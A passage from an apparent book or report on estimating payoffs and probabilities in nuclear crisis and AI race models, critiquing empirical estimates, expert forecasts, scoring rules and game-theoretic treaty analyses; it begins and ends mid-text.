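Signorino and Tarar applied this game to 58 crises between 1885 and 1983, collected earlier by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, in which one state threatened a country and a defender threatened to respond. The attacker used force in 24 of them. Each utility, apart from the two that they held constant, was a weighted sum of features such as the balance of forces, and the same weights applied to every crisis. These are some of the weights, with standard errors in brackets:

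| Feature | Defender's utility for war | Attacker's utility for war |
|---|---|---|
| Defender has nuclear weapons | 6.65 (2.64) | −9.18 (5.29) |
| Ratio of front-line troops, defender's side to attacker | 5.49 (2.92) | −12.57 (5.29) |
| Ratio of standing forces and first reserves | 4.17 (2.38) | −6.23 (3.28) |
| Defender has an alliance with the threatened country | 13.46 (7.68) | 12.68 (5.26) |

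Ratios within a column are meaningful, but comparisons between columns are not, because the columns belong to different players. For example, nuclear weapons matter as much to the defender as raising the ratio of front-line troops by 1.2. This is the single scale that Amadae objected to, since it lets enough troops make up for the lack of any other advantage.

The model matched the attacker's decision in 56 of the 58 crises (96.5%) and the outcome in 54 (93.1%). Always guessing that the attacker would hold back would have been right 34 times. However, Signorino and Tarar estimated 21 parameters from these 58 crises, after dropping features that were not statistically significant. With fewer than three crises per parameter, a close fit to the same crises is weak evidence that the payoffs are right.

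The attacker's utility for an unopposed victory, which Vick had simply set at 10, is one of Signorino and Tarar's least certain estimates. They gave it the same value for all attackers and estimated it at 13.46, with a standard error of 12.74, so a 95% interval runs from about −12 to 38. The gap between victory and the status quo can still vary between crises, but only because the model lets the value of the status quo differ between attackers.

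Other conclusions depend less on exact values. When the attacker is twice as strong as the defender's side, and there is little trade or arms supply between the defender and the threatened country, the estimated probability of war is 0.02, because the defender gives in. When the defender's side has three quarters of the attacker's strength and these ties are slightly closer, the probability is 0.96. It drops to 0.24 when the defender's side is a quarter stronger than the attacker and the ties are closer still. Arming a weak defender can therefore raise the probability of war before lowering it. The estimates determine only where the probability peaks. The rise and fall come from the order of moves in the game, since a war requires a defender willing to fight and an attacker who isn't yet afraid to.

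Signorino and Tarar also removed particular crises from the data, estimated the payoffs again, and checked whether the model could predict the removed crises. In June 1937, Soviet troops seized islands on the border of Manchukuo, a state in northeast China that Japan controlled. Japan matched the Soviet forces at the scene, and the Soviets left. A year later, the Soviets occupied a hill on the same border. Japan sent about half as many troops as the Soviets had, and the two sides fought. The model gives a probability near 1 that the Soviets would back down in 1937, and a 0.97 probability of war in 1938.

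This is much better evidence than the overall fit, although the choice of which features to keep in the model was based partly on the same crises. The model also leaves out a difference between the two cases. By 1938, Japan was deep in a war with China, and Soviet leaders may have chosen that moment because they doubted Japan could fight a second war at the same time. If so, less fear of a wider war would explain part of what the model attributes to troops at the border.

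In the Berlin Blockade of 1948, the Soviet Union cut off land routes to the western sectors of the city. In the model, the probability that the Soviets would not escalate is near 1 if the United States has nuclear weapons and near 0 if it doesn't. The model also predicts that the United States would have surrendered Berlin without them. Historians disagree about how much the weapons mattered, partly because the bombers that Washington sent to Europe could not carry them. The weight for Soviet fear of a nuclear-armed defender, −9.18, is less than two standard errors from zero, so the true effect could be far smaller than this comparison suggests.

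One weight in the table looks wrong because it suggests that an alliance between the defender and the threatened country makes war more attractive to the attacker. Fearon (2002) explained how such a result can arise. States choose which crises to enter, and a state that challenges a country with a committed ally has probably already decided it is willing to fight. Signorino and Tarar accepted this as a likely explanation, since their game starts only after both sides have made threats and they lacked the data to include the earlier stage. Their payoffs therefore describe states that were ready to start a crisis, and the 58 cases leave out governments that were too afraid to make a threat.

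### The price of backing down

Leaders who make a threat and then back down may lose votes, office or standing at home, a loss political scientists call an audience cost. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018) explain in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* that many thought audience costs couldn't be measured, because leaders who faced large ones would foresee them and never back down, so the costs would never be observed.

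Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco estimated audience costs from how often states start disputes and how often they back down in them. The data cover 179 pairs of countries over the 180 months from 1993 to 2007. In the model, each country in a pair chooses a peaceful action, a threat or an attack every month. A country incurs its audience cost if it lowers the level of conflict while its opponent maintains or raises it. The researchers let each country have its own cost, whereas earlier work had assumed that the cost depends on how democratic a country is.

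Backing down lowers every country's estimated payoff, although the procedure did not require this result. Most of the ten largest losses, known as audience costs, belong to democracies. However, the correlation between audience costs and the usual democracy score is only 0.18, and North and South Korea have similar audience costs. In 81% of cases, raising a country's audience cost makes it more likely to start disputes, because its opponent expects it to stand firm and gives way sooner. Opponents also become less willing to start disputes, and in 65% of cases the overall effect is more peace.

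These percentages come from changing the costs inside the model, and nobody has observed a country's cost rising while all else stayed the same. Counting correct predictions would also be a weak test of the model, because about 97% of the recorded actions were peaceful and someone who always predicted peace would nearly always be right.

The estimated number also may not measure the political penalty it is named after. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco controlled for trade, military strength and several other influences, but took no position on what produces the cost. The number could therefore also reflect anything else that makes a country reluctant to back down, such as a habit of expecting its opponents to give way first. The model also gives India the same cost for backing down to Pakistan as to any other country, which seems unlikely.

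### Assumptions behind the estimates

Researchers have to choose a game before they can estimate its payoffs statistically. In Signorino and Tarar's game, the defender can fight or give in but can't offer a compromise, so a compromise would have to be counted as one of the three listed outcomes. If attackers often expected one, their hope of a deal would appear in the estimates as a preference for war or victory. Researchers also have to specify how much players care about the future. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco assumed that each month counts for 90% as much as the one before, which makes a benefit a year away worth 28% of the same benefit today. They fixed this figure because it can rarely be estimated with models of this kind.

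The two-move game also assumes that the attacker's estimate of the probability that the defender will fight equals d, the probability the analyst calculates. This assumption is close to Harsanyi's view that beliefs follow from payoffs and mutual rationality, and it rules out systematic misjudgment. Lebow and Stein cited Egypt's war minister, who estimated in May 1967 that Egyptian forces could handle an intervention by the American Sixth Fleet on Israel's side.

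The earlier numbers show how this kind of mistake distorts the estimates. The attacker values the prize at 2 and war at −2, and the defender fights with probability 0.76. If attackers wrongly believe that the probability is 0.3, they attack about 74% of the time instead of 21%. A researcher who assumes that they believe 0.76 will conclude that the prize is worth 9.7 to them, even if the researcher knows that they value war at −2. The researcher has mistaken a low fear of retaliation for a high value on the prize, as Lebow and Stein feared. This time the error comes from the estimation itself, not from adjusting the numbers by hand.

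Estimating payoffs in a game with several equilibria requires one more assumption. The two-move game avoids the problem because the defender moves last, but in Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco's game both countries choose at once every month, and the same payoffs can support a peaceful equilibrium or a hostile one. They assumed that each pair of countries stayed in a single equilibrium for all 15 years, and estimated which one from the data, along with the payoffs. This assumption is reasonable for describing the past but riskier for predicting the effect of a change in payoffs, since a large enough change might move two countries to another equilibrium, as Aumann and Drèze's side bets might do to Rowena and Colin.

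### Nuclear war and AI races

Ellsberg's v21 and v12 are the Soviet utilities for striking first and for being struck in an all-out nuclear war, which no two nuclear-armed states have ever fought. The nuclear weights in Signorino and Tarar's table don't measure these utilities, because they reflect how states behaved when a defender had nuclear weapons, in crises where nobody used them.

Suppose researchers assembled 58 comparable crises between nuclear powers, none of which ended in nuclear war. That record would be consistent with any probability of nuclear war up to about 5% per crisis. It would constrain utilities even less. The lower we set the utility of nuclear war, the more probable a record without one becomes, so the best-fitting value is minus infinity, which Vick had rejected as absurd. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco had a small version of this problem when estimating audience costs.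 They couldn't estimate one for a country that had never been in a dispute, because the fit kept improving as the audience cost grew.

An AI race model needs payoffs for winning, for losing, and for a catastrophe that harms everyone, but no race to build powerful AI has yet ended in any of these outcomes. Data on companies' past decisions to release or delay a system would be easier to collect and might reveal something about smaller stakes such as revenue. But researchers could not use those decisions to separate a company's utility for a catastrophe from its belief about how likely one is. Government spending on early warning has the same limitation for estimating the utility of war.

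## Asking experts for the probability of nuclear war or AI catastrophe

Researchers can ask people for their probabilities instead of inferring them from past decisions. Savage doubted that such answers have much to do with how people act when something is at stake. A scoring rule, which is a formula that rewards or penalizes forecasters once the outcome is known, partly meets his objection by giving them a stake in their answers.

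### Rewarding an honest forecast

The Brier score is the square of the difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. In October 2022, the forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a 16% probability that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a year. Russia did not, so the forecast scores 0.16², or about 0.03. If Russia had, the forecast would have scored 0.84², or about 0.71.

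Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p and reports f. Her expected score is

p × (1 − f)² + (1 − p) × f² = p × (1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the last term depends on her report, and it is zero when f equals p. If she believes 16%, she expects a score of 0.134 for reporting 16%, 0.147 for reporting 5% and 0.154 for reporting 30%, so she does best by reporting what she believes. A single score is weak evidence of her accuracy, though. Someone who had said 0% would have scored better than Samotsvety on this question, but even if 16% was exactly right, there was an 84% chance that Russia would hold back.

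For rare events, the incentive to report honestly almost disappears. If a forecaster believes that the probability of nuclear war this year is 1% but reports 0.1%, her expected score gets worse by 0.009², or 0.000081. At $1,000 per point, the lie costs her eight cents. It won't show up in her record either. No nuclear war occurred in the 66 years from 1955 to 2021. The chance of such a period without one is 52% if the annual risk is 1% and 94% if it is 0.1%, so the evidence favors the lower figure by less than two to one.

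Scoring also fails if a war would make money less valuable or leave nobody to collect it. The minister in the earlier example gave war a probability of 0.2 and expected a dollar to be worth a tenth as much to him afterward. If he pays his Brier penalty in dollars, his best report is 0.02/0.82, or 2.4%, the same wrong answer he gave when offered bets. If he expects no one to survive to collect the penalty, his best report is zero.

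A forecast about 2045 is hard to score because the outcome won't be known for years. Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) partly avoided this wait in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, a survey for the Forecasting Research Institute, by also asking each participant to predict the median expert's answer. They cite evidence that this method, reciprocal scoring, can produce forecasts as accurate as those scored against actual outcomes. But a participant who thinks most experts exaggerate the danger scores well by predicting the experts' exaggerated answer. For a nuclear catastrophe, the method directly tests only how well participants know experts' opinions.

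### Hellman's chain of events

An analyst can break the path to nuclear war into steps instead of asking for a single probability. Martin Hellman, an electrical engineer at Stanford University, did this in 2008 for a crisis like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. *Nuclear Weapons, Risk and Hope* (Hellman, 2012) lists the four steps: an event that could start a crisis, the crisis itself, the first use of a nuclear weapon, and full-scale war. The annual probability of war is the rate of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given the step before it.

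Hellman put the rate of starting events at 6% a year and the chance that one leads to a crisis at about a third, which gives one crisis every fifty years. The last two steps to nuclear war have never happened, so he gave ranges for their probabilities. Baum (2018), in *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War*, reports the result as between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The upper figure is 25 times the lower one, and the whole difference comes from those ranges. Baum thought the first two steps should have ranges too. Hellman regarded the result as a lower bound because it leaves out every other way a war might start.

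Hellman later preferred a rougher method. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he looks for an annual risk that is clearly too high and one that is clearly too low, then chooses an estimate between them. He rejects 10% because, at that rate, the world would have had about a one in 1,000 chance of surviving the previous 66 years. He rejects 0.1% because it would mean that deterrence could continue for about 1,000 years before destruction became a serious prospect. At a rate of one major crisis every 66 years, that period would contain fifteen crises like the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and he thinks at least one would likely end in nuclear war. He concludes that the risk is around 1% a year, give or take a factor of three.

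The argument against 0.1% depends on how dangerous the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 was, and President Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, disagreed about that. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, while Bundy put the risk of a nuclear exchange at one in 100. Fifteen such crises would almost certainly produce a war if each carried a one in three chance, but the chance would be only 14% at Bundy's odds.

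Hellman had good reason to think Bundy's figure too low, because American officials did not know that Soviet submarines near Cuba carried nuclear torpedoes or that Soviet troops on the island had battlefield nuclear weapons. His own numbers for such incidents are less well supported. He suggested a roughly 25% chance that one submarine would have fired its torpedo, reasoning that one of the two officers involved wanted to.

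Averaging Kennedy's and Bundy's estimates doesn't resolve their disagreement, because the result depends on the type of average. According to Baum, a 2013 study by Lundgren used their figures to estimate a 21.3% risk of nuclear war in the Cuban crisis. This matches the ordinary average of Bundy's 1% and the midpoint of Kennedy's range. A geometric average, which compares the estimates by their ratio instead of their difference, would give 6.5%.

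### Why a factor of ten matters

If the annual risk r stays constant, the chance of at least one nuclear war in an 85-year lifetime is 1 − (1 − r)^85.

| Annual risk | Risk over 85 years |
|---|---|
| 0.02% | 1.7% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.33% | 25% |
| 1% | 57% |
| 3% | 92% |

If the risk of nuclear war is 1% a year, a child born today is more likely than not to experience one, but at 0.02%, the lower end of Hellman's first estimate, the child almost certainly won't. Hellman used the calculation to judge between the views of two former US secretaries of defense. James Schlesinger had said that the country would have to rely on nuclear deterrence more or less forever, and Robert McNamara had said that doing so would destroy nations. An estimate that is right to within a factor of ten is enough to choose between them.

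The annual risk of nuclear war varies. Hellman thought that the worst month of 1962 probably accounted for more than a tenth of the total risk since 1955. In *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Hellman (2022) compares the years before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the war to playing every year. With a six-chambered gun, the risk rises from about 1% a year to 17%.

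### Four approaches at Johns Hopkins

Hellman's argument for a rough estimate appeared in a study by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. James Scouras, a senior scholar at the laboratory, edited the study. In *On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Scouras (2021) names four approaches to judging how likely deterrence is to fail: historical case studies, expert judgment, probabilistic risk assessment of the kind Hellman used, and complex systems theory, which considers how parts may interact to cause failures that no single part would cause.

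Andrew Bennett, who wrote the chapter on case studies, thought the method could not yield precise estimates of past risks, but that a fuller list of close calls could help establish a lower bound. Secrecy hides some close calls, so the true number is presumably higher than the public one. Risk assessment can combine such cases into an overall estimate, but it relies on judgment for any step that has never occurred. Experts can supply that judgment, though Scouras warned that people are poor at stating how uncertain they are.

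Scouras declined to give a probability of nuclear war. He thought existing estimates came from either intuition or very simple analysis, and that the question might have no answer precise enough to be useful. He still expected that trying to answer it would produce insights for policy, much as Ellsberg valued his own model for the questions it raised.

### What experts say when surveyed

Williams and colleagues asked for the probability that, by 2045, one or more incidents involving nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within five years. Their superforecasters were people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The last column shows the range that contained the middle half of each group's answers.

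| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| US public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median of 5% by 2045 works out to about 0.24% a year. Hellman's 1% a year would imply 19% by 2045, higher than about three quarters of the experts' answers. Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* combines historical evidence with the views of experts and forecasters to estimate the probability of nuclear war at about 1.1% a year. That figure could include wars that killed fewer than 10 million people, which the experts' 5% excludes, so the two estimates may differ less than they appear to.

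These experts were not a random sample. The researchers emailed 514 specialists, and few participants came from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East. A third of the 151 experts and superforecasters gave at least one answer that the researchers discarded, often because it broke the rules of probability. For example, a person's overall estimate of the chance of a catastrophe can't be higher than both their estimate if an event happens and their estimate if it doesn't. The researchers discarded fewer than 5% of the forecasts, a fairly low share for a survey that took the typical participant nine hours. But a survey can't measure a single set of probabilities for someone who gives incoherent answers, because that person doesn't have one, at least on those questions.

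Experts disagree more when they have to judge each step toward a war. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops in which 36 experts and forecasters considered hypothetical crises in 2029. The crises began with 25 deaths and could lead by several steps to a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis with China, the highest estimate of the probability of such an attack was about 10^20 times the lowest. One participant's answers implied a probability of about one in eleven.

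Disagreements about each step multiply along a chain. If each of five steps has a 10% chance of following the one before, the last happens once in 100,000 crises, but with a 1% chance at each step it happens once in 10 billion. Two people who differ by a factor of ten about each step therefore differ by a factor of 100,000 about the outcome. The workshops found no relationship between participants' fields of expertise and their estimates, so choosing experts from a particular field would not have removed the spread.

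### Podvig against Baum

Brookings' *How not to estimate the likelihood of nuclear war* recounts a public argument, set off by the war in Ukraine in 2022, over whether such numbers mean anything. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argued that nuclear strikes are too rare for anyone to calculate their frequency, so turning this frequency into a probability is meaningless. Seth Baum, director of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, replied that Podvig's objection applies only to the frequentist approach, which infers an event's likelihood from similar past events. In the Bayesian approach, a probability is a degree of belief that a person revises as evidence arrives, so it doesn't require a long record of nuclear wars.

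Baum is right about what the numbers mean. Savage's method can measure a person's probability for an event that has never happened. If an analyst would rather have a prize depend on nuclear war happening this year than on a fair coin landing heads seven times in a row, the analyst assigns nuclear war a probability of at least 1/128, or about 0.8%.

But Podvig's point also applies to where the belief comes from. Suppose one analyst starts in 1955 with no idea of the annual risk of nuclear war and treats every value from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After 66 years without a nuclear war, Bayes' rule gives her a probability of 1/68, or 1.5%, for the next year. A second analyst starts as if he had already seen 1,000 years without one. After the same 66 years, his probability is 1/1,068, or about 0.09%, barely below the 0.1% he started with. Both reason correctly, but their estimates differ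 by a factor of about 16 because they started with different assumptions.

The Brookings commentary sides with neither man. It argues that nobody can adjudicate between subjective estimates, and recommends that analysts make relative claims such as "more than yesterday" instead of giving percentages, then look for ways to make nuclear use less rewarding. This advice is sensible, since we can see that a hotline is useful without knowing the probability of war, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend on reducing the risk. Using words instead of numbers also hides disagreement. Williams and colleagues recall that the US Joint Chiefs of Staff gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba a 30% chance of success and described this to Kennedy as "a fair chance", which he reportedly took to mean that the odds were favorable.

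Spencer Graves, who has proposed estimating nuclear risk from lists of past incidents, argues that refusing to speculate about the probability amounts in practice to treating it as negligible. That goes too far, because the Brookings commentary gives no number and still urges action. His argument does apply when a budget omits nuclear war because nobody could quantify the risk.

### Narrower questions

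Hellman's work also led Congress to request a study from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The resulting report, *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), finds that analyzing narrower problems may be more valuable to decision-makers than estimating the overall risk. Its examples include problems that engineers can study by testing systems and counting failures, such as whether a command system's communications work as intended and how often a detector at a border crossing misses radiation.

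A 1985 study by Marsh, which Baum describes, estimated how often two false alarms would coincide. American warning systems had produced about one serious false alarm a year, and some launch plans required both radar and satellites to report an attack. A Soviet land-based missile took about 27 minutes to arrive, so the second false alarm would have to occur within 27 minutes of the first. With 525,600 minutes in a year, the annual chance is about 27/525,600, or once in 20,000 years. The calculation assumes that the alarms are unrelated, and the chance would be far higher if a single cause triggered both. Engineers can look for such causes in a way that they can't inspect a leader's willingness to start a war.

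The National Academies also describe first-strike stability analysis, which compares the weapons each side would have left depending on who attacked first. This provides evidence about the physical outcomes behind Ellsberg's v21 and v12, but not about the utilities themselves. The National Academies note that game theory is limited by what analysts know about what adversaries "know, want, and have", and weapon counts cover only what they have.

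Comparisons between steps are also more robust than estimates of the total probability. If a crisis must pass through every step to reach all-out war, cutting the probability of any one step by 1% cuts the total by 1%, whether the total is one in 100,000 or one in 10 billion. The Carnegie workshops calculated this kind of benefit for each participant and found fairly similar rankings across all three groups. The steps after the first nuclear use usually ranked near the top, but participants struggled to suggest practical ways to make them less likely. The Carnegie Endowment saw more promise in discouraging states from putting nuclear forces on alert early in a crisis.

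### Forecasts of AI catastrophe

Nobody can build a chain of near misses for human extinction caused by AI, so estimates of its probability depend even more on judgment. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters and specialists in catastrophic risks forecast several dangers. Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*, in a summary written by a language model, gives the median expert's probability of extinction from AI as 3%. In the same tournament, the median probability that nuclear weapons would reduce the human population by at least a tenth by 2100 was 8% among 12 experts and 4% among 88 superforecasters. The experts' 3% and 8% don't show that they feared nuclear weapons more than AI, because losing a tenth of the population is much less extreme than extinction.

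Some of the tournament's questions about progress in AI have since resolved. According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. On the Brier scale, where 0 is perfect, a forecast of 9.7% for something that happens scores 0.82 and one of 24.6% scores 0.57, while always answering 50% would have scored 0.25.

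Both groups therefore underestimated AI progress on these questions, the superforecasters more than the experts. But the comparison covers only outcomes that occurred, so a person who answered 100% to every question would have a perfect score. Forecasts for outcomes that didn't occur are also needed to tell whether the experts were better informed or just more inclined to expect change. Someone who underestimates how fast AI improves may also still be right about whether it will kill everyone.

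To decide whether to slow AI development, a government needs separate estimates of the risk of catastrophe with a race and without one, and AI race models need them too. An overall estimate of 3%, even if accurate, could mean that the risk is 5% with a race and 1% without one, with each equally likely, or that it is 3% either way. Williams and colleagues asked for this kind of comparison in their nuclear survey, and told participants to count only the effects of a policy, not what its adoption would reveal about relations between states. The median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter.

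### Whose belief a forecast reports

All these forecasts are analysts' probabilities of an event, but a deterrence model needs a leader's belief about a rival. The experts' 5% covers catastrophes from any cause, including wars between India and Pakistan. Even if that figure is exactly right, we can't infer from it whether leaders in Moscow expect an American attack.

American officials have sometimes estimated the probability of a rival's actions. The Carnegie Endowment cites journalist Bob Woodward's report that in the fall of 2022, US intelligence agencies saw a 50% chance that President Putin would order the use of tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine encircled Russian troops in Kherson. This estimate helped prompt a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow of the consequences. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later explained American reluctance to supply long-range weapons by saying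 that even a rise in the possibility of Russian nuclear use from 5% to 15% would be extremely serious.

The agencies' 50% is closer to what a model needs, because it is one government's estimate of how another would respond to a particular event. But President Biden's own estimate may have been different. The 50% is also about what Putin would do, and a model that explains his choice would need his own belief about how the United States would respond. Putin has little reason to reveal that belief. Russia gains bargaining power if other governments think it is willing to use nuclear weapons, so any number he gave might be meant to strengthen the threat.

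Kennedy was a leader and did give a number, but it was his probability of war, not of a Soviet attack. Suppose he thought there was a 40% chance that he would order an air strike on Cuba, a 90% chance that a strike would lead to war, and no chance of war without one. His probability of war would then be 36%. It would also be 36% if he was sure he would wait but thought there was a 36% chance that the Soviets would attack anyway. Both beliefs fit the odds he gave. In Ellsberg's model, however, p is the probability that American leaders assign to a Soviet strike if they wait, which is zero under the first belief and 0.36 under the second.

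## AI race models built on assumed values and risks

With no finished AI race to learn from, modellers choose most of their payoffs and probabilities themselves.

### Enmity between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise ends in disaster.

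In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team assigns a utility of 1 to its own success, 0 to a disaster, and 1 − e to a rival's success, where e is the team's enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In a standard gamble, a team with an enmity of 0.3 is indifferent between a rival's safe success and a 70% chance of its own success with a 30% chance of disaster. Enmity is the highest risk of disaster that a team would accept to win instead of a rival. One could ask the head of an AI company how high that risk is, but the researchers gave every team the same e and varied that shared value.

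Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, because the winner matters only if the AI turns out to be safe. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which costs it the size of the cut divided by n. The gain and the cost balance when

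s = µ / (e × n)

or, if this is more than 1, every team chooses full safety. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With two teams and µ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know all capabilities |
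|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 47% | 23% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because some teams learn that they need to take risks. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and a leader that knows its nearest rival is close behind does so to stay ahead.

These percentages depend entirely on assumed inputs, so they are not forecasts. The assumptions include the rules that gaining one unit of safety means losing exactly one unit of capability and that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. The directions of the effects are much more robust than the percentages. In all three columns, the risk falls or stays at zero if enmity falls or if capability matters more (a higher µ), and the first column is always the safest.

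The effect of adding teams is less robust. If teams know only their own capability and have an enmity of 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% when µ is 1 but lowers it from 2.1% to 0.5% when µ is 6. Only weak teams take risks in this version of the model, and when capability matters a lot, the best of five teams is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues found this reversal by plotting the risk for two and five teams over a range of µ.

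### A treaty that depends on the value of winning

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) discuss fitting AI chips with a processor that would let one country verify how another uses them. In an appendix, they put specific numbers into a model of whether two powers would keep a treaty that relied on this processor. Each power can comply or secretly break the rules. Once a violation is discovered, the other power also abandons the treaty, and the two race.

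Mutual compliance has a utility of 1. Losing the race has a utility of 0, and so does a catastrophe. The agreement is stable if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance that the defector wins < 1

If winning is worth 2 and the defector has a 70% chance of winning, breaking the treaty is worth 2 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 1.12 when the chance of catastrophe is 20%, and 2 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.98 when it is 30%. The pair of governments with the 20% risk would break the treaty, and the pair with the 30% risk would keep it.

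This result depends partly on giving a loss to the rival a value of zero. An analyst can freely choose two values on a von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, but Aarne and Petrie fixed the values of three of the four outcomes. If losing to the rival is instead worth 0.2, then at the 30% risk the defector gains another 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.04. Breaking the agreement is then worth 1.02, and the second pair would break it as well. Aarne and Petrie acknowledged that states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI, and that allowing for this could make defection more tempting, but they still expected their basic conclusions to hold.

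In their example, winning is worth at most 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. A defector would then need at least a 74% chance of winning, which they thought unlikely if the chips revealed violations quickly. They based the 10% on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. They raised the figure because the survey question allowed for international coordination and probably left out smaller catastrophes, such as a great-power war.

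The value of winning, set at 1.5, has no such source. Aarne and Petrie describe it as a balance between two views of what states want. A state that is nearly indifferent to further gains would put the value near 1, while one that values territory and resources in proportion to how much it has would put it between 2 and 10. With a 10% chance of catastrophe, any value above about 2.2 makes defection worthwhile, even for a state that is caught at once and has only a 50% chance of winning the race. The second kind of state would therefore break the treaty at most values in its range. Aarne and Petrie plotted how the required chance of winning changes with the other two inputs, and warned that the result is quite sensitive to the value of winning.

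In a standard gamble, a state that values winning at 1.5 is indifferent between the agreement and a two-thirds chance of victory with ruin otherwise. In the example, a defector with a 74% chance of winning and a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe has about a two-thirds chance of winning and avoiding catastrophe. The threshold therefore restates the assumed preference, as Vick's break-even probability does.

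The appendix also misstates a threshold. It says the agreement is stable whatever the defector's chances if the probability of catastrophe is above 1 divided by the value of winning, but the inequality requires a probability above 1 minus that fraction. The two thresholds agree when winning is worth 2, but the stated one is too low for higher values. When winning is worth 4, the stated threshold is 25% and the correct one is 75%.

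One conclusion needs none of these values. Faster detection lowers the defector's chance of winning, and this makes the agreement more stable whatever victory is worth. (A credible threat to sabotage the defector's project would lower the same chance.)

### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Some authors instead argue from how states rank the outcomes. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual cooperation but would rather race than be the only one holding back. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that states value relative capability above safety, which leads them to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

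An ordinal argument of this kind seems to avoid the problem of measurement, as it did in Zagare's arms race. But racing is a gamble, and one can't rank a gamble against a sure outcome without some idea of its probabilities and utilities. Aarne and Petrie's model, with winning worth 2 and a 70% chance for whoever defects first, produces both games:

| | 20% chance of catastrophe | 30% chance of catastrophe |
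|---|---|---|
| Break the agreement while the rival complies | 1.12 | 0.98 |
| Both comply | 1 | 1 |
| Both race from an even start | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Comply while the rival breaks the agreement | 0.48 | 0.42 |

The left column is a prisoner's dilemma and the right column is a trust dilemma. Choosing between these names therefore means making a claim about expected utility, and that claim is reliable only when the top two numbers are far apart.

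Two RAND studies try to explain the change from one game to the other. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon present a model in which cooperation can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) reports that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to race games could also create conditions for cooperation.

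### A risk that doubles as a speed advantage

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) asked when self-interest would lead a state to join a moratorium on superintelligence, or even to pause alone. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that wins after pausing is certain to have a safe system. A state that wins after racing has a safety level s of 0.85, so it has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. The pause is temporary, since one state still wins even if both pause.

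A safe win has a utility of 1, a safe loss 1 − W, and a catastrophe −C. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and C is the cost of losing control of the AI. The chance of winning follows a logistic contest, an S-shaped curve that turns a lead in capability, Δ, into a probability. If both states make the same choice, the state in front wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/σ))

where exp(x) is 2.718 raised to the power x and σ represents uncertainty about the technology. Racing against a state that pauses multiplies the odds of winning by exp(B), with B = (1 − s)/σ. If σ is 0.1, B is 1.5, and a state that starts level with its rival raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% by racing alone.

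For two such states with W = 1, losing is worth 0. If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C), so pausing is better if C is above 1.59. If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.18 − 0.82 × 0.15C, because it leaves an 18% chance of a safe win and an 82% chance that the rival wins and may cause a catastrophe. Racing is then worth 0.5 × 0.85 − 0.15C, so pausing is better only if C is above 8.86.

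For other values, let L be the probability that a state loses if both make the same choice. The conditions for pausing are

If the rival pauses: C ≥ W × L × (1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1

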